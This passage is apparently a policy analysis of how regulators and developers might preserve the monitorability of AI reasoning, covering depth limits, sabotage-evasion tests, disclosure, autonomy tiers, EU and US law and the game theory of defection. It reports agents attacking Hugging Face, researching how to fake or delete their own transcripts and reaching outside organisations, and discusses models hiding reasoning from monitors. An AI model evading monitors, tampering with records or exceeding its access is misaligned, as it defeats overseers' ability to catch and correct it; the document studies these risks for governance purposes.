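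The limit would have little effect on developers today, but it could deny them large efficiency gains later. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) describes a July 2026 study of experimental agents that exchanged internal numbers instead of words. They finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text, and generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. With the same saving, a coding agent that now writes 12,000 tokens per task would write about 2,000 to 3,500. Real coding work might benefit much less, but gains like these are why a developer would want to use such a design.

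A developer can stay within the limit and still train a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that a common kind of reinforcement learning can make models easier to monitor, though the effect depends heavily on the training data. They also found that a model can get better at reasoning without becoming more transparent. The limit can also miss agents that share stored internal numbers, because this sharing may add little to the depth count. Redwood Research, in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), therefore asks companies to disclose separately how their agents communicate.

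A fixed number would also become outdated as ordinary models grow deeper. Redwood suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of some open model's depth, and a regulator could express a limit in the same way. The rule should name a specific open model, because a limit tied to the newest one would rise as soon as open developers adopted loops.

### Requiring the model to pass a test

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a different rule in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026). Developers could use any design, but could deploy a model internally only if it can't complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. In such a test, the model gets an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug, and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. The monitor is about as capable as the model and may use whatever interpretability methods the developer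 uses in practice. Testers have to make a serious effort to help the model succeed, because they are testing its ability to evade the monitor rather than its willingness.

Hubinger argues that developers' risk reports depend above all on the claim that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected. That claim currently depends on readable reasoning, and he thinks latent reasoning is harmful almost entirely because it would undermine the claim. Some defenders of latent reasoning expect interpretability methods to make up for the lost text. Hubinger says that if they are right, they should be able to show this in a test. A developer that fails the test can improve its monitor or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor.

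Hubinger doesn't set a pass mark, but a regulator could use this measure:

undetected sabotage = share of attempts that succeed × share of successes that the monitor misses

Suppose the limit is 2%. If the model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the monitor can miss up to one success in five. At 80%, the monitor can miss only one in forty. A less capable model could therefore pass with a mediocre monitor, but the developer would have to improve the monitor as its models became more capable.

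Hubinger would start with a joint statement by developers, a call for legislation or some form of transparency, so at first developers would probably test their own models. They could make the test easier by putting less effort into helping the model succeed, or by choosing convenient tasks. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, 2025) reports that scores varied widely between sets of questions and were lowest on the hardest set. Guan and colleagues have published most of the datasets OpenAI uses to evaluate monitorability, and code for scoring the results. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests, but a developer could also train a model on them, so a regulator would need some unpublished tasks.

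A model could also pass the test with a monitor that its developer never runs outside the test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face if the system had been running. A rule based on test results should therefore require the developer to use the same monitor in practice.

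### Before or after the money is spent

A commenter who tentatively supported Hubinger's proposal wanted to combine it with a design rule, because an existing model is hard to stop. By the time anyone can run the test, many people have worked hard on the model and the company has strong incentives to use it. They can dispute how much help the testers should have given the model, or whether the results apply to real use. The commenter expected the company to resolve such disputes in favour of deployment, and to try a little extra training rather than start again with another design.

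Hubinger's side could answer that a developer who expects to fail will avoid the risky design from the start. How strongly the test deters the developer depends on whether a failed result would stand:

expected loss = chance of failing × chance that the result stands × cost of retraining

Suppose the new design has a 25% chance of failing the test and retraining would cost £400 million. If the developer must retrain after every failure, the expected loss is £100 million, and the developer should use the design only if it saves more than that. If the developer expects to get four out of five failures excused, the expected loss falls to £20 million. A test with a strict, independent judge therefore has some of a design rule's influence on early design choices, while a test that the developer judges itself has much less.

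The commenter also objected that tests cover only the behaviours people know to look for. Reading a chain of thought can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and a model could lose much of this information without its test score changing.

Hubinger replied that it is easier to keep a new design out of the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitorability than to forbid it without any. The commenter doubted that the evidence would arrive in time. A new design might at first make little difference to what a model can do without writing anything down, but make this ability grow faster in each later generation. For example, suppose today's model can silently solve problems that take a person three minutes. With the old design this figure doubles every 12 months, and with the new one every 8 months:

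after one year: 6 minutes (old), 8.5 minutes (new)

after three years: 24 minutes (old), 68 minutes (new)

One study's range for Astra was 8 minutes to an hour, so researchers could easily miss the difference after one year. They would be more likely to see it after three years, but by then the developer might have built several generations of models on the new design.

A design rule, however, may forbid something harmless or miss the real cause. Ferreira and colleagues could monitor small latent-reasoning models quite well on some tasks. If Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it was more capable, a ban on loops would not have prevented most of the decline. Another commenter favoured Hubinger's proposal because a test applies whatever the cause, and thought terms such as "neuralese" were too vague to enforce consistently.

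A third commenter considered it certain that written reasoning will become harder to understand as developers train larger models, but unclear how much this matters. The commenter gave designs with no fixed limit on serial depth only about a 25% chance of becoming a problem, but thought they could quickly become much more dangerous. The commenter also thought a ban on these designs was feasible because they have a precise mathematical definition.

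This is a good argument for combining a generous depth limit, which would exclude the extreme designs, with a test for models within the limit. Davies and Bearman say that no frontier developer has been confirmed to use latent reasoning that bypasses text, so such a limit would be much easier to adopt now than after a company has built its business on such a design.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have suggested a more flexible version, which Davies and Bearman summarise. A developer that departs from written reasoning would have to show that its model is no harder to monitor. This would allow harmless designs to go ahead. But before the main training run, the developer would have to rely on evidence from small trial models, and the results might not hold for the full-sized model.

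### Requiring disclosure

Comparable information about many models could make either rule easier for developers to accept and help regulators set better limits. In September 2026, Redwood proposed that companies report the approximate opaque serial depths of all their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. The reports would also cover research prototypes that a company may never release, so outsiders would learn about a new design while the company could still abandon it fairly cheaply.

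Companies would also share evidence of how monitorability varies with design and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method produces a near-frontier model with much greater depth. The experiments would include stress tests, in which researchers try to get a model to reason or act in ways that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.

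Finally, each company would publish a policy saying which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how it will trade performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research effort goes into these designs. A company could satisfy the trade-off requirement with a sentence about weighing benefits and risks carefully, so a rule could require a number, such as how many percentage points of monitor performance the company would give up to halve the cost of running a model.

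Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest made a more detailed proposal for system cards in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to chains of thought and to report four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. Davies and Bearman's November update counts access, together with details of the architecture, as a fifth. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October and gave all three companies the same marks:

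| Indicator | What the developer provides | Disclosure by all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests for misleading reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitoring system | Partial |
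| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set of indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each one. This is only weak evidence for the four indicators on which every company got a partial mark, because a partial mark could mean that the company had tested a single type of task or published a summary instead of the raw data. The companies also use different definitions and mostly private tests, so a software company choosing between their coding agents couldn't simply compare the scores.

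This drawback results partly from a deliberate choice. Davies and Bearman specify what to disclose but not which test to use, so that developers can adopt better methods and have no single test to optimise for. But a developer can then choose the test that makes its model look best. A regulator could reduce the risks of selective testing and of optimising for a single test by requiring one common test, with new tasks each year, alongside the developer's own.

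The indicators also differ in value. For faithfulness, Davies and Bearman want tests of whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint it used, whether its answer changes when someone alters the reasoning, and whether it performs worse when someone paraphrases the reasoning. Worse performance after paraphrasing would suggest that the exact wording carries hidden information. *Monitoring Monitorability*, however, treats proof of faithfulness as unnecessary for most practical purposes. The company running the coding agent mainly needs to know how many harmful actions its monitor would miss, so detection is more directly relevant to it than faithfulness.

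Uplift can fall for different reasons. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful actions from actions alone and 90% when it also reads the reasoning, an uplift of 30 points. If action monitoring improves and the figures become 85% and 90%, uplift falls to 5 points. It also falls to 5 points if the reasoning becomes less informative and the figures become 60% and 65%. Developers should therefore publish the separate results, as Davies and Bearman recommend, and not just the difference.

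Davies and Bearman chose the indicators by scoring 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how informative each one is and whether outsiders can verify it. They left out whether training puts pressure on the content of the chain of thought, because it scored 1 for verifiability, despite scoring 5 for information. That is a serious gap, since they describe such pressure as the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. The scores are partly a matter of judgment, because two authors assigned them and defined only the ends of the scale.

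Disclosure takes staff time and computing power for the tests, and the developer gives up some secrecy. It doesn't oblige the developer to act on the results. OpenAI released Astra despite reporting its lower monitorability, and drew heavy criticism, including from a US senator. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. But OpenAI's report let outsiders argue about the release. Google DeepMind has since described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible.

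### Making autonomy conditional on monitorability

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for legal limits on autonomous AI research and development, with safeguards that become stricter as autonomy, capability and risk increase. Baronchelli reports in *Neuralese in plain English* (2026) that Microsoft argues people should be able to monitor advanced agents before giving them more autonomy in this work. This condition would apply directly to a developer that uses its coding agent to build the next model, but a legislator would have to extend it to cover an ordinary software company.

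Such a rule could have several levels. At the lowest, the agent only suggests code. At the next, it runs commands in an isolated environment, and at the highest it changes live systems overnight. Suppose the company gives the agent 10,000 tasks a day and one task in 100,000 leads it to attempt a seriously harmful action, which is about one attempt every ten days. If a monitor stops 80% of these attempts, one gets through about every 50 days, and if it stops 98%, one gets through about every 500 days. A regulator might accept an 80% monitor for isolated work but require the 98% one for live systems.

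This rule would probably cause less conflict than a pass-or-fail test. A developer whose model falls short can still use or sell it with less autonomy, and so has less reason to dispute the result. The rule would slow the operator's work and take up staff time. If the agent needed approval for 2% of its 10,000 daily tasks and each approval took three minutes, the operator would need ten hours of staff time a day. Staff could save most of that time by approving requests without reading them, which would formally comply with the rule but defeat its purpose.

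Microsoft proposes a mix of internal, third-party and government testing, with mandatory government tests before the release of the most advanced models. *Microsoft Warns AI Agents Are Talking in 'Neuralese' Humans Can't Read* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants to reserve these tests for true frontier models so that smaller and open-weight developers aren't overloaded with compliance work. Microsoft would also give every agent an accountable owner and limited permissions, and have systems outside the model enforce those limits and keep independent records. Independent records matter because an agent may tamper with its own. Baronchelli notes that, according to Microsoft, agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts.

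Microsoft asks governments for graduated limits, but its draft code of conduct sets a stricter design rule for its own models. Scribner reports that the code forbids them to use neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Microsoft's warning about current agents is less well supported. Smith wrote that agents were beginning to communicate in neuralese, but Scribner points out that he didn't say which agents or how common this was.

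A ban on neuralese also wouldn't stop agents from giving ordinary words private meanings. Baronchelli and colleagues had groups of ten agents play a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Some agents called the objects "red" or "green" although they had no information about colour. By the end of a follow-up experiment, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. A guessing game differs greatly from software development, but a monitor could misread a team of coding agents that had developed private meanings like these. Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words mean to them.

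| What the rule fixes | What someone measures | Who checks | When it binds | Main cost to the developer | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Opaque serial depth | Auditor with access to the design | Before training | Efficiency of the forbidden designs | Write uninformative text; let agents share internal numbers |
| Test result | Sabotage that a monitor misses | Developer at first, preferably an outside tester | Before internal use | Retraining after a failure | Test half-heartedly; leave the monitor off in practice |
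| Disclosure | Depth, monitoring results and the company's policy | Outside reviewers | At each report | Staff time, testing, some secrecy | Choose flattering tests; publish a vague policy |
| Autonomy | How well overseers can follow and stop the agent | Developer, third parties and, at the frontier, government | Before each increase in autonomy | Slower work, more human approval | Approve requests without reading them |

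### Checking that developers comply

Under any of these rules, the developer holds most of the evidence. Davies and Bearman propose giving raw chains of thought to governments, accredited researchers and evaluators embedded in the company. They would not release them to the public, because competitors could train models on them and some contain dangerous information. Developers that took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, have already given it access to internal models and those models' raw reasoning.

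Developers guard their architectures more closely. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share highly relevant details with outside evaluators, but warned of a high risk of accidental leaks. Redwood suggests that evaluators could verify depth figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims confidentially. That may be enough for a disclosure rule, but it would be safer to have an embedded evaluator calculate the depth from the design if a profitable model could break a legal limit.

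The evaluator also has to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty ways to govern AI models in use, including monitoring their chains of thought. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, but Ansari found that this readiness depends on the operator cooperating and users having limited skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. An operator could also use fine-tuning (further training on its own data) to remove safeguards built into the model, although controls outside the model might survive. If the software company fine-tunes the coding agent on its own code, the developer's test result no longer applies exactly to the model the company is running, and someone should repeat the test.

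A regulator also has to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Ansari objects that such thresholds ignore computing power used after training, so they can miss a smaller model that becomes highly capable by reasoning for longer. Redwood's comparison with the best public models of six months earlier would cover that model, but someone would have to choose the capability tests.

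### How long a rule can depend on readable reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum calls chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and recommends it only as one of several layers of protection, partly because highly advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. If the decline that the UK's AI Security Institute has measured continues, a law that requires only a readable chain of thought could soon require text that is of little use for monitoring.

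Hubinger's test would stay useful for longer because the monitor may use any method. If written reasoning stopped being informative, developers would have to either find another way to catch sabotage or stop deploying new models. But inspecting a model's internals isn't yet reliable enough to replace reading its reasoning. If no developer could pass, governments would face great pressure to relax the test.

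Readable reasoning is fragile, which can also be a reason to protect it now. The commenter who wanted to combine Hubinger's test with a design rule argued that the rule would give interpretability researchers more time. A drafter who accepts this argument could set the depth limit to expire, perhaps after three years, and let the regulator renew it.

The limit should be renewed until other methods, without using the chain of thought, work at least as well as monitors that read it did when the rule began. If those monitors caught 90% of planted sabotage, the other methods should have to catch at least 90% on tasks that are at least as hard. Davies and Bearman suggest giving less priority to preserving the chain of thought if it no longer improves monitoring. But if that alone ended the limit, a developer could escape it by making its models' reasoning less informative.

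## Choosing who imposes the requirement and how it is enforced

A depth limit, a sabotage test or a duty to disclose takes effect only once someone adopts it. A legislature can back its rule with fines but may take years to pass it. A buyer can add a condition to its next contract, but the condition covers only the products it buys. A financial supervisor can already examine the lender's models, but outside enforcement is much newer for the developer of the coding agent's model.

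### What the EU code makes developers report

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. Providers can choose whether to sign a code of practice that sets out one way to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that signing creates a presumption that the provider complies with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply and has to show this in some other way.

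A signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places a model on the market. The report must include whatever the Office needs to understand material changes in risk. Two of the code's examples concern monitorability: a new architecture that makes models materially more efficient or capable, and a chain of thought that people find less legible. A much more efficient looped model could fall under the first, and a decline like Astra's could fall under the second.

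If the Office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report containing this information without delay. The signatory normally has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also keep a detailed description of the architecture ready in case the Office asks for it. The Office could use that description to calculate opaque serial depth, although the code doesn't mention the measure.

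Signatories also have to give independent evaluators free access to a model's chains of thought, "if available", including those of the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Models that count as no riskier than one already shown to be safe are an exception.

In 2025, researchers asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the code as turning that request into a filing to the AI Office. That is broadly right, though the code gives legibility only as an example of what a provider might report, and it does not set a score, specify a test or prohibit any design. The public gets a summary at most, so the software company running the coding agent may never see the details.

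Martino Lena objects that providers decide for themselves what counts as relevant and how to describe it. When OpenAI released Astra, for example, it treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Adding evaluators wouldn't settle whether that was good enough, because it is partly a judgment about how much risk to accept. Martino Lena wants the Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments, and to have each developer state its choice and the principles behind it. The Office could then see which developers were outliers. The list might include, for example, how large a decline in monitorability the developer accepted, and in exchange for what.

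### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) said the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

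For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. Whether that deters the provider depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose the provider saves €200 million by using a cheaper design and leaving the loss of monitorability out of its report:

chance of the maximum fine needed to deter = €200 million ÷ €600 million ≈ 33%

If the provider thinks the chance of being caught is only 20%, it still expects to gain from concealment. The Office could also order the provider to change or withdraw the model, which might cost more than the fine.

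The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office later questioned the two companies about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. This is a good argument for binding powers, since under a voluntary scheme the Office would have had only those documents.

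*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Anyone drafting a new rule should settle the equivalent question in its text. A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, and may never sell it, so a report due when the model reaches the market could arrive after the most dangerous period.

Enforcement also needs staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole implementation team for the Act to 200. The Office can get some help from insiders and customers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a confidential whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build AI systems on someone else's model. If the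 software company sold a product built on the coding agent's model, it could use that channel to report the developer.

The drafters suggested reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. That is slow for this subject, because if the length of task that models can do without written reasoning doubles every year, as it did for some time before Astra, it grows fourfold between reviews.

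### US law stops at disclosure and testing

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, but several states have acted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS covering the period to June 2026, finds four duties common to the state measures it examined. Developers must adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks they find. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, follow this pattern.

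None of these four duties requires a developer to make its model interpretable or keep the model's reasoning readable. Of the measures that have passed, Illinois's S.B. 315 goes furthest because it requires a third-party evaluation. Lawmakers in California and New York considered similar requirements but dropped them, and California now only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An evaluator in Illinois might look at monitorability, but S.B. 315 does not require the developer to make the model understandable.

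The state laws could still have some effect on monitorability, because developers must implement their frameworks as well as publish them. If a developer committed in its framework not to release a model whose monitor missed more than a certain share of planted sabotage, a state could try to enforce that commitment, though a developer that expects this may write something vaguer.

These laws are also narrow. The current state bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so they do not cover harms such as an unfair loan refusal. The federal government could also block or override them. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override them.

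Proposals for binding federal rules have not yet become law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced in September 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, which is a lot for a small developer but well below the EU's maximum for a very large one. The federal approach has otherwise relied on cooperation. CSIS reports that an executive order issued in June set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to companies' models before release. Federal policy does mention interpretability, but as a field of research to invest in.

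### Supervisors of banks and insurers

The lender answers to a different kind of authority, Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, whose guideline on model risk, E-23, covers AI and takes effect in May 2027. In July, Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. Although a guideline is not a statute, an institution that ignores one has to explain why to the supervisor that oversees the rest of its business.

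In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued influential guidance asking banks to have each important model challenged by competent people who didn't build it. Such guidance doesn't have the force of law, and agencies can replace it without asking Congress, so they can quickly adapt it to new kinds of model or weaken it. A lender therefore has to check which version applies and whether it covers the model in question.

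A supervisor can make opaque models more expensive without banning them. Suppose validators need four weeks a year to check a black box properly and one week to check a scoring table. A lender that replaces 20 black boxes saves:

20 × (4 − 1) = 60 weeks of staff time a year

That is more work than one full-time employee can do. The lender can keep a black-box model where the gain in accuracy justifies the extra work, and it has a reason to check whether the gain is large enough.

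Having the existing financial supervisor impose the requirement suits a lender better than a new AI statute would, because the supervisor already has examiners, access to loan records and a continuing relationship with the firm. The requirement reaches the company that developed the model only if the supervisor makes the lender pass it on by contract. A software company outside finance has no such supervisor.

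### Government purchases and research money

Governments can also pay for interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes three proposals. The US government would fund research through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results. Its agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability specialists, who would look for national security weaknesses in AI systems and try to fix them. The government would also favour interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. The memo cites SABER, an existing defence programme that assesses AI-enabled battlefield systems, as an example of the kind of testing it proposes.

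For purchases, the memo suggests counting a system's opacity as part of its cost. Suppose an agency is choosing between two coding agents, and a serious undetected failure would cost it $5 million. It estimates the risk of such a failure at 6% for the opaque agent and 1% for the more interpretable one:

opaque agent: $1.0 million + 6% × $5 million = $1.3 million

interpretable agent: $1.2 million + 1% × $5 million = $1.25 million

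The agency should buy the interpretable agent even though its price is 20% higher. But if the first risk were 4% instead of 6%, the opaque agent would be cheaper at $1.2 million. The decision therefore depends on figures that agencies can't yet estimate well. The proposal also requires ranking systems by interpretability, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult. The memo suggests that NIST could develop the necessary metrics, though even this might be premature.

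Until then, the software company could set simpler terms, requiring its supplier to provide raw chains of thought to the company's monitor, report the monitor's results on a named test, and give notice before switching to a design with more latent reasoning. A small customer may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms, but a government or a group of large buyers might. The terms need no legislation and can apply from the next contract. However, a developer can still sell a monitorable model to the government and a cheaper, less readable one to everyone else.

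Research funding doesn't bind anyone, but it could make every other policy instrument less burdensome. If researchers found a way to keep reasoning readable with little loss of efficiency, developers would have much less reason to resist a rule.

### Voluntary commitments

Companies can act fastest when they only have to agree among themselves. Twenty of them signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, more than two years before the EU could enforce its rules on their models. CSIS counts these commitments among the least demanding of the nine frameworks it compares.

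The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) heavily qualifies its recommendations. It recommends that developers report monitorability results "as appropriate" once standard evaluations exist, and that they prefer, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to look nice. A developer under commercial pressure could easily conclude that other considerations justify such training.

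The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will largely determine whether the auditors examine monitorability.

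Individual developers also make promises. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI has said that it won't accept any further loss of monitorability after Astra. The promise is useful, but OpenAI would measure the loss itself and could change its mind. Anthropic's conduct in September shows how much can depend on a company's discretion. It did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. No regulator made either decision, though both may have been reasonable.

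### Why each developer gains by defecting

A developer may sincerely want everyone to keep models' reasoning readable and still stop doing so itself. Suppose developers A and B each earn £1 billion a year while they keep their models' reasoning readable. A developer that switches to latent reasoning saves £300 million in computing costs. Its lower prices also take £400 million in profit from a rival that hasn't switched. But each switch increases the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, at an expected cost of £400 million to each developer.

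If only A switches, A earns 10 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 13 and B earns 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. If both switch, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 10 + 3 − 4 − 4 = 5.

| Profits of A, B | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| A switches | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by switching, and the same is true for B. If both follow their own interest, each earns 5 instead of 10. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes this as a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit if developers keep monitorable designs, but each developer may abandon them for fear that its competitors will outdo it.

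Real developers make this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation more likely. Suppose B notices A's switch after a year and then switches too. A gains 3 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year, so it is worse off overall by the end of the second. If B takes three years to notice, A gains 9 first and takes almost two more years to lose it. Quick detection therefore makes defection less attractive. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers publish monitorability results every quarter or with each new model, partly because this would show who was breaking the norm and assure the others that their rivals were also making sacrifices to preserve monitorability.

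This reasoning fails if A expects its early lead to be decisive. Lower profits later won't deter a developer that thinks a year's lead will let it build much more capable models before anyone can respond.

### How the size of the tax determines what is needed

Delaney and colleagues argue that the choice of mechanism depends on how large the monitorability tax is compared with the benefit to society. The same example can show why. Say a developer saves s by switching, where s was 3 above. The 4 it takes from its rival cancels out its own accident cost of 4, so it always gains s by switching. We can also assume that a developer caught breaking a public promise loses 2 in reputation, and that each switch also costs the public 6.

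If s is below 2, a voluntary norm is enough, because breaking it costs more than it saves.

If s is between 2 and 8, each developer would break the norm. When both switch, each earns 2 + s, which is less than the 10 each would earn if the norm held. They need a law or an agreement with real penalties, and they have good reason to support one.

If s is between 8 and 14, the developers would rather both switch, so industry agreements stop being useful. Only a government that counts the public's losses would insist on readable reasoning, and it should expect the industry to resist. When both developers switch, they save 2s in total but lose 16 to accidents, and the public loses 12. If s is above 14, the savings exceed the combined losses, and on these figures a rule would do more harm than good.

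The thresholds are invented, and nobody knows the real value of s because no developer has published a cost comparison for latent reasoning in frontier models. The harm is even harder to estimate. A government therefore can't yet tell which of these cases it is in.

A domestic law also binds only some of the competitors. If A is subject to it and B is a foreign company that isn't, A earns 2 while B earns 13. A government may tolerate this if the saving is small and few customers leave. If the saving is large, A will lobby for repeal, and the government will want other countries to adopt the same rule. Governments have not yet made such an agreement about readable reasoning. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU is interested in a global AI deal now that the US midterm elections are over, but a general deal might not include a requirement this specific.

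Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that would be useful whatever the tax turns out to be. Developers should improve their monitorability evaluations and publish the results in system cards. Governments should develop ways to verify compliance before they need them. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of designs, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

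### How to verify compliance

Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for company agreements, domestic laws and international agreements. In each case, someone has to check whether the developer described its design truthfully and whether it is also running an undeclared model.

Outsiders can do some of this with ordinary access to a model. If the model can suddenly do much more without written reasoning, they can treat that as a reason to ask questions, although, as with Astra, they won't be able to tell the cause from the jump alone.

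Outsiders can check the design itself only if the developer cooperates or an insider informs them. Redwood Research (2026) wants outside checks on depth figures. Davies and Bearman compared developers' disclosures, and want embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation to repeat the comparison with deeper access than the public has. Employees know about undeclared models, so a protected channel for whistleblowers may reveal more than a scheduled inspection.

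Rival states would each want evidence that doesn't depend on the other's employees. Inspectors could eventually use security features built into AI chips, or separate devices attached to them, to check what large groups of chips are doing. Much of this technology still needs research, and it would have to confirm that a model stays within a depth limit without revealing the rest of its design. A government with that much access to another country's computers could also abuse it.

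| Instrument | Legal force | Speed | Reach | Cost to firms | Actual case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Binding Act with fines; voluntary code | About two years from law to enforcement | Providers that place models on the EU market | Evaluations, reports, access for evaluators | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
| US state law | Binding, but open to federal challenge | A year from California's veto of one bill to a milder law | Large developers | Mostly documents; outside evaluation in Illinois | California's S.B. 53 |
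| Financial supervision | Guidance backed by a supervisor's other powers | Fast to revise; firms need time to adapt | Banks and insurers | Validation staff | Canada's E-23 |
| Procurement and funding | Terms of a contract or grant | Next contract or budget | Firms that want the money | Meeting the terms or losing the sale | SABER |
| Voluntary commitment | None beyond reputation | Weeks or months | Companies that sign | Low, since they can withdraw | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
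| Agreement between states | Binding, but hard to enforce | Probably years | Developers in the countries that join | Monitorability tax and inspections | None yet on readable reasoning |

### Do such rules protect incumbents?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects large companies from competition. The fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A reporting duty that costs $3 million a year would take 0.03% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 6% at one with $50 million.

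Legislators can largely address this by exempting small developers. US bills often use thresholds based on training compute, together with its cost or the developer's revenue. The leaders of the group that drafted the EU code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under its safety chapter, and the code lets smaller firms file less detailed reports. But thresholds can become outdated. The same drafters warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

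Design rules make the problem harder. A new company with few chips might use latent reasoning to compete with a rival that has many, and a depth limit would prevent this. Applying the limit only to models near the frontier would let the newcomer grow, but the limit would take effect just as the company became a serious competitor. A test of undetected sabotage is fairer in this respect, because the newcomer could use any design in which its monitor could detect sabotage.

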